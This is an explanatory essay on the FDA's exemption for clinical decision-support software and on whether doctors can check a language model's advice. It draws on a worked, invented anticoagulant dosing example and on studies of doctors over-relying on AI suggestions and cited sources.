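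The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the legal definition of a device covers some software. In December 2016, Congress excluded certain decision-support software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, a software function must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
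2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's lab results or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

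Software that fails a condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, so the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, so a developer could meet it even if hardly anybody reads the evidence the program shows.

### What counts as a basis

The FDA explains how it interprets the conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable independent review in other ways. According to the full text, which a consultancy transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the software or its labelling should describe:

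- the intended users and patients
- the medical information that the software needs as input
- how the developer built and validated the software, in plain language, with the data and the study results
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The doctor should also have access to the sources behind a recommendation. A summary of the general approach is enough, without an account of the model's weights, and the guidance gives "AI/ML techniques" as an example.

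In the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if it names the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and points out missing data. A program that ranks treatments for depression fails because doctors can't open the full studies behind the ranking or see which studies best match the patient. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because it doesn't let doctors understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

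That last requirement comes closest to calling for the causes of a recommendation. If fixed code produces the recommendation, the developer can read the variables from the code. A language model can also list variables, but its list is a stated rationale, and such rationales often omit real influences. The guidance leaves open whether a model's own list would meet the requirement.

FDA official Aneesh Deoras briefly addressed language models at a public meeting in March 2026. He said that software using one "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its advice (transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The FDA therefore applies the same test to language models as to other software.

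Urgent advice fails the fourth condition because the doctor has too little time to review it. The FDA also expects people in a hurry to show more automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours fails for this reason, although Deoras said some other 24-hour predictions might pass. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

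More specific rules may be years away. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle which uses of generative AI count as devices. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. So for now, doctors who consult a language model depend heavily on their own ability to check its advice.

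### One dose with two kinds of trace

Suppose a doctor is reviewing an 80-year-old woman's long-term treatment with a blood thinner. Her kidneys remove the drug from her body, so too high a dose could make her bleed. The normal dose on the drug's label is 60 mg twice a day. The label reduces this to once a day if her creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys clean the blood, is below 30 mL per minute. The patient and the label are invented, but the formula for the clearance is a standard one:

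clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Two programs both recommend 60 mg once a day, but they leave different traces:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL, with the date and a link to the lab report | "Her kidney function is reduced" |
| Guideline | The passage from the drug's label, with its version | "In line with current recommendations" |
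| Arithmetic | (140 − 80) × 60 / (72 × 1.5) × 0.85 = 28 mL per minute | None |
| Conclusion | 28 is below 30, so once a day | "A cautious dose is therefore appropriate" |

The first trace contains two kinds of evidence that the second lacks. One is a source the model did not write, which the doctor can open and compare with the advice. The other is a calculation that anyone can repeat with the same result. The second program's paragraph may be entirely true, but the doctor can judge only whether it sounds right unless she finds the lab report and the label herself.

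The difference matters most when the advice is wrong. If the first program omitted the factor for women, it would calculate a clearance of 33 instead of 28 and recommend twice the correct daily dose. The doctor could find the mistake with a calculator, and a few lines of code could find it every time. The doctor might also notice that the patient's recorded weight of 60 kg is a year old. If the patient now weighs 68 kg, her clearance is 32 and she should take the drug twice a day. The second program could write an equally fluent paragraph for either dose.

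The doctor can do all this without knowing what caused the model to propose the dose. Even if the model had simply repeated a common dose from its training data, the label and the arithmetic would still support it, so interpretability would add little here.

Checkable evidence can still be incomplete. The patient may take another medicine that makes bleeding more likely, and confirming that the first program's arithmetic is correct would not reveal this. A full trace would show that the program never opened her list of medicines, but someone would have to look for that gap. A separate check could require the program to retrieve the list before recommending a dose.

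Under the FDA's guidance, a single recommended dose would fail the third condition because it is a specific instruction rather than a set of options. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The first program would have a good chance of meeting the fourth condition if its developer also described how it had validated the software. The second would probably fail that condition, much like the program for depression.

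### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors use sources they can read. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model answer from the passages it finds. The 46 participants, from 21 countries, all worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They rated whether each source contained enough information to support the answer, and could then change their own answer.

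Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The results depended heavily on whether the doctor thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
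| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors abandoned a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. The doctors' ratings were still useful. On questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time if most of them found a supportive source, and 65.8% otherwise.

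The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive. The doctors rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have accepted the answer first and then read the sources more generously. No group saw the answers without sources. The study therefore can't establish that the sources caused the doctors to give in, although it gives good reason to worry that they did.

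The doctors also had to work quickly. Chanda and colleagues expected the whole session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question. The software highlighted the relevant sentences but hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook. A doctor who read the whole guideline might catch more errors, but in a busy clinic many would probably read only the highlighted text.

Chanda and colleagues suggest testing, as one remedy, software that marks whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject. This distinction is easier to draw for doses than for many diagnoses. When a label gives a limit of 30 mL per minute, a passage cited for the dose is unlikely to be relevant without also settling the question.

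### Written reasoning and wrong diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations without sources. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without a model or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

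| Advice | Accuracy of the model's diagnoses | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps doctors recognise when the model is wrong. The reasoning looks much safer than the list, but the model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison rests on very few patients.

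Part of the gain may come from better advice, since the model was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of reading the reasoning. The reasoning group still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the diagnosis and explanation. But when they compared only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with little explanation, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This comparison leaves out the cases where the advice differed, which may be where reasoning helps most. The evidence that reading the reasoning improves a doctor's judgement is therefore mixed.

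The radiologists also seem to have paid limited attention to whether the reasoning was correct. When the model's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was also right, and 94.0% of the time if it was wrong. Many may have recognised the disease from the scan without needing the explanation. But a hospital could not take their agreement as evidence that they had checked the reasoning.

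Doctors can also defer to a machine that gives no reasons. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The review calls it plausible that fluent text makes this problem worse, but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

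Checking advice also takes time, and language models have not clearly saved doctors any. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with the model took 519 seconds per case and scored 76%, compared with 565 seconds and 74% for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, adjusting for decision time and text length reduced the reasoning group's advantage over radiologists without advice to 4.6 points.

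### Proven accuracy without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not sacrifice accuracy for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it works. Evidence that patients improved justified these treatments. London applies the same standard to software. If careful tests show that an opaque system diagnoses a disease more accurately than an explainable one, choosing the explainable one could harm patients. He also insists that developers validate a system for the specific task doctors will use it for.

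The recent experiments give this argument some support. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who saw its advice. In the 2024 trial, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it. The dermatologists were no more accurate than CORA alone. In all three studies, human review did not improve on the model's answers, and current models are considerably stronger than the ones tested. However, these were written cases with the relevant facts already selected. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one who notices that a lab result belongs to another patient.

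American law already allows London's approach. A developer who can't show the basis for each recommendation can have the software regulated as a device and prove that it performs well. Many clinicians might prefer that arrangement. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how such devices perform, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The exemption for decision support instead relies on the doctor to catch errors.

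The main reply to London is that average accuracy doesn't show how reliable a program is for a particular patient. Suppose a dosing program is right for 970 of 1,000 patients (97%), but for only 30 of the 50 with severe kidney disease (60%). A doctor who knew only the average would trust it far too much when treating one of those 50. London could answer that the developer should have tested the program on people with kidney disease, and his demand for specific validation suggests he would. But nobody can validate a program separately for every combination of age, illness and medication.

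The comparison with aspirin also has limits. A doctor may not know how a drug works, but every tablet contains the same substance, which trials have tested at known doses. A language model produces new advice for each patient from their current record. Tests can measure how often that advice is right, including when the record is wrong, but a doctor can't use them to determine whether a particular patient's record is wrong.

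London's argument is about explanations of how a system works. It is a good reason not to wait for a full account of a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to leave out the lab result, the label and the arithmetic. Even if the dosing program were right 99% of the time, the doctor would still need to see that it had used the patient's weight from last year.
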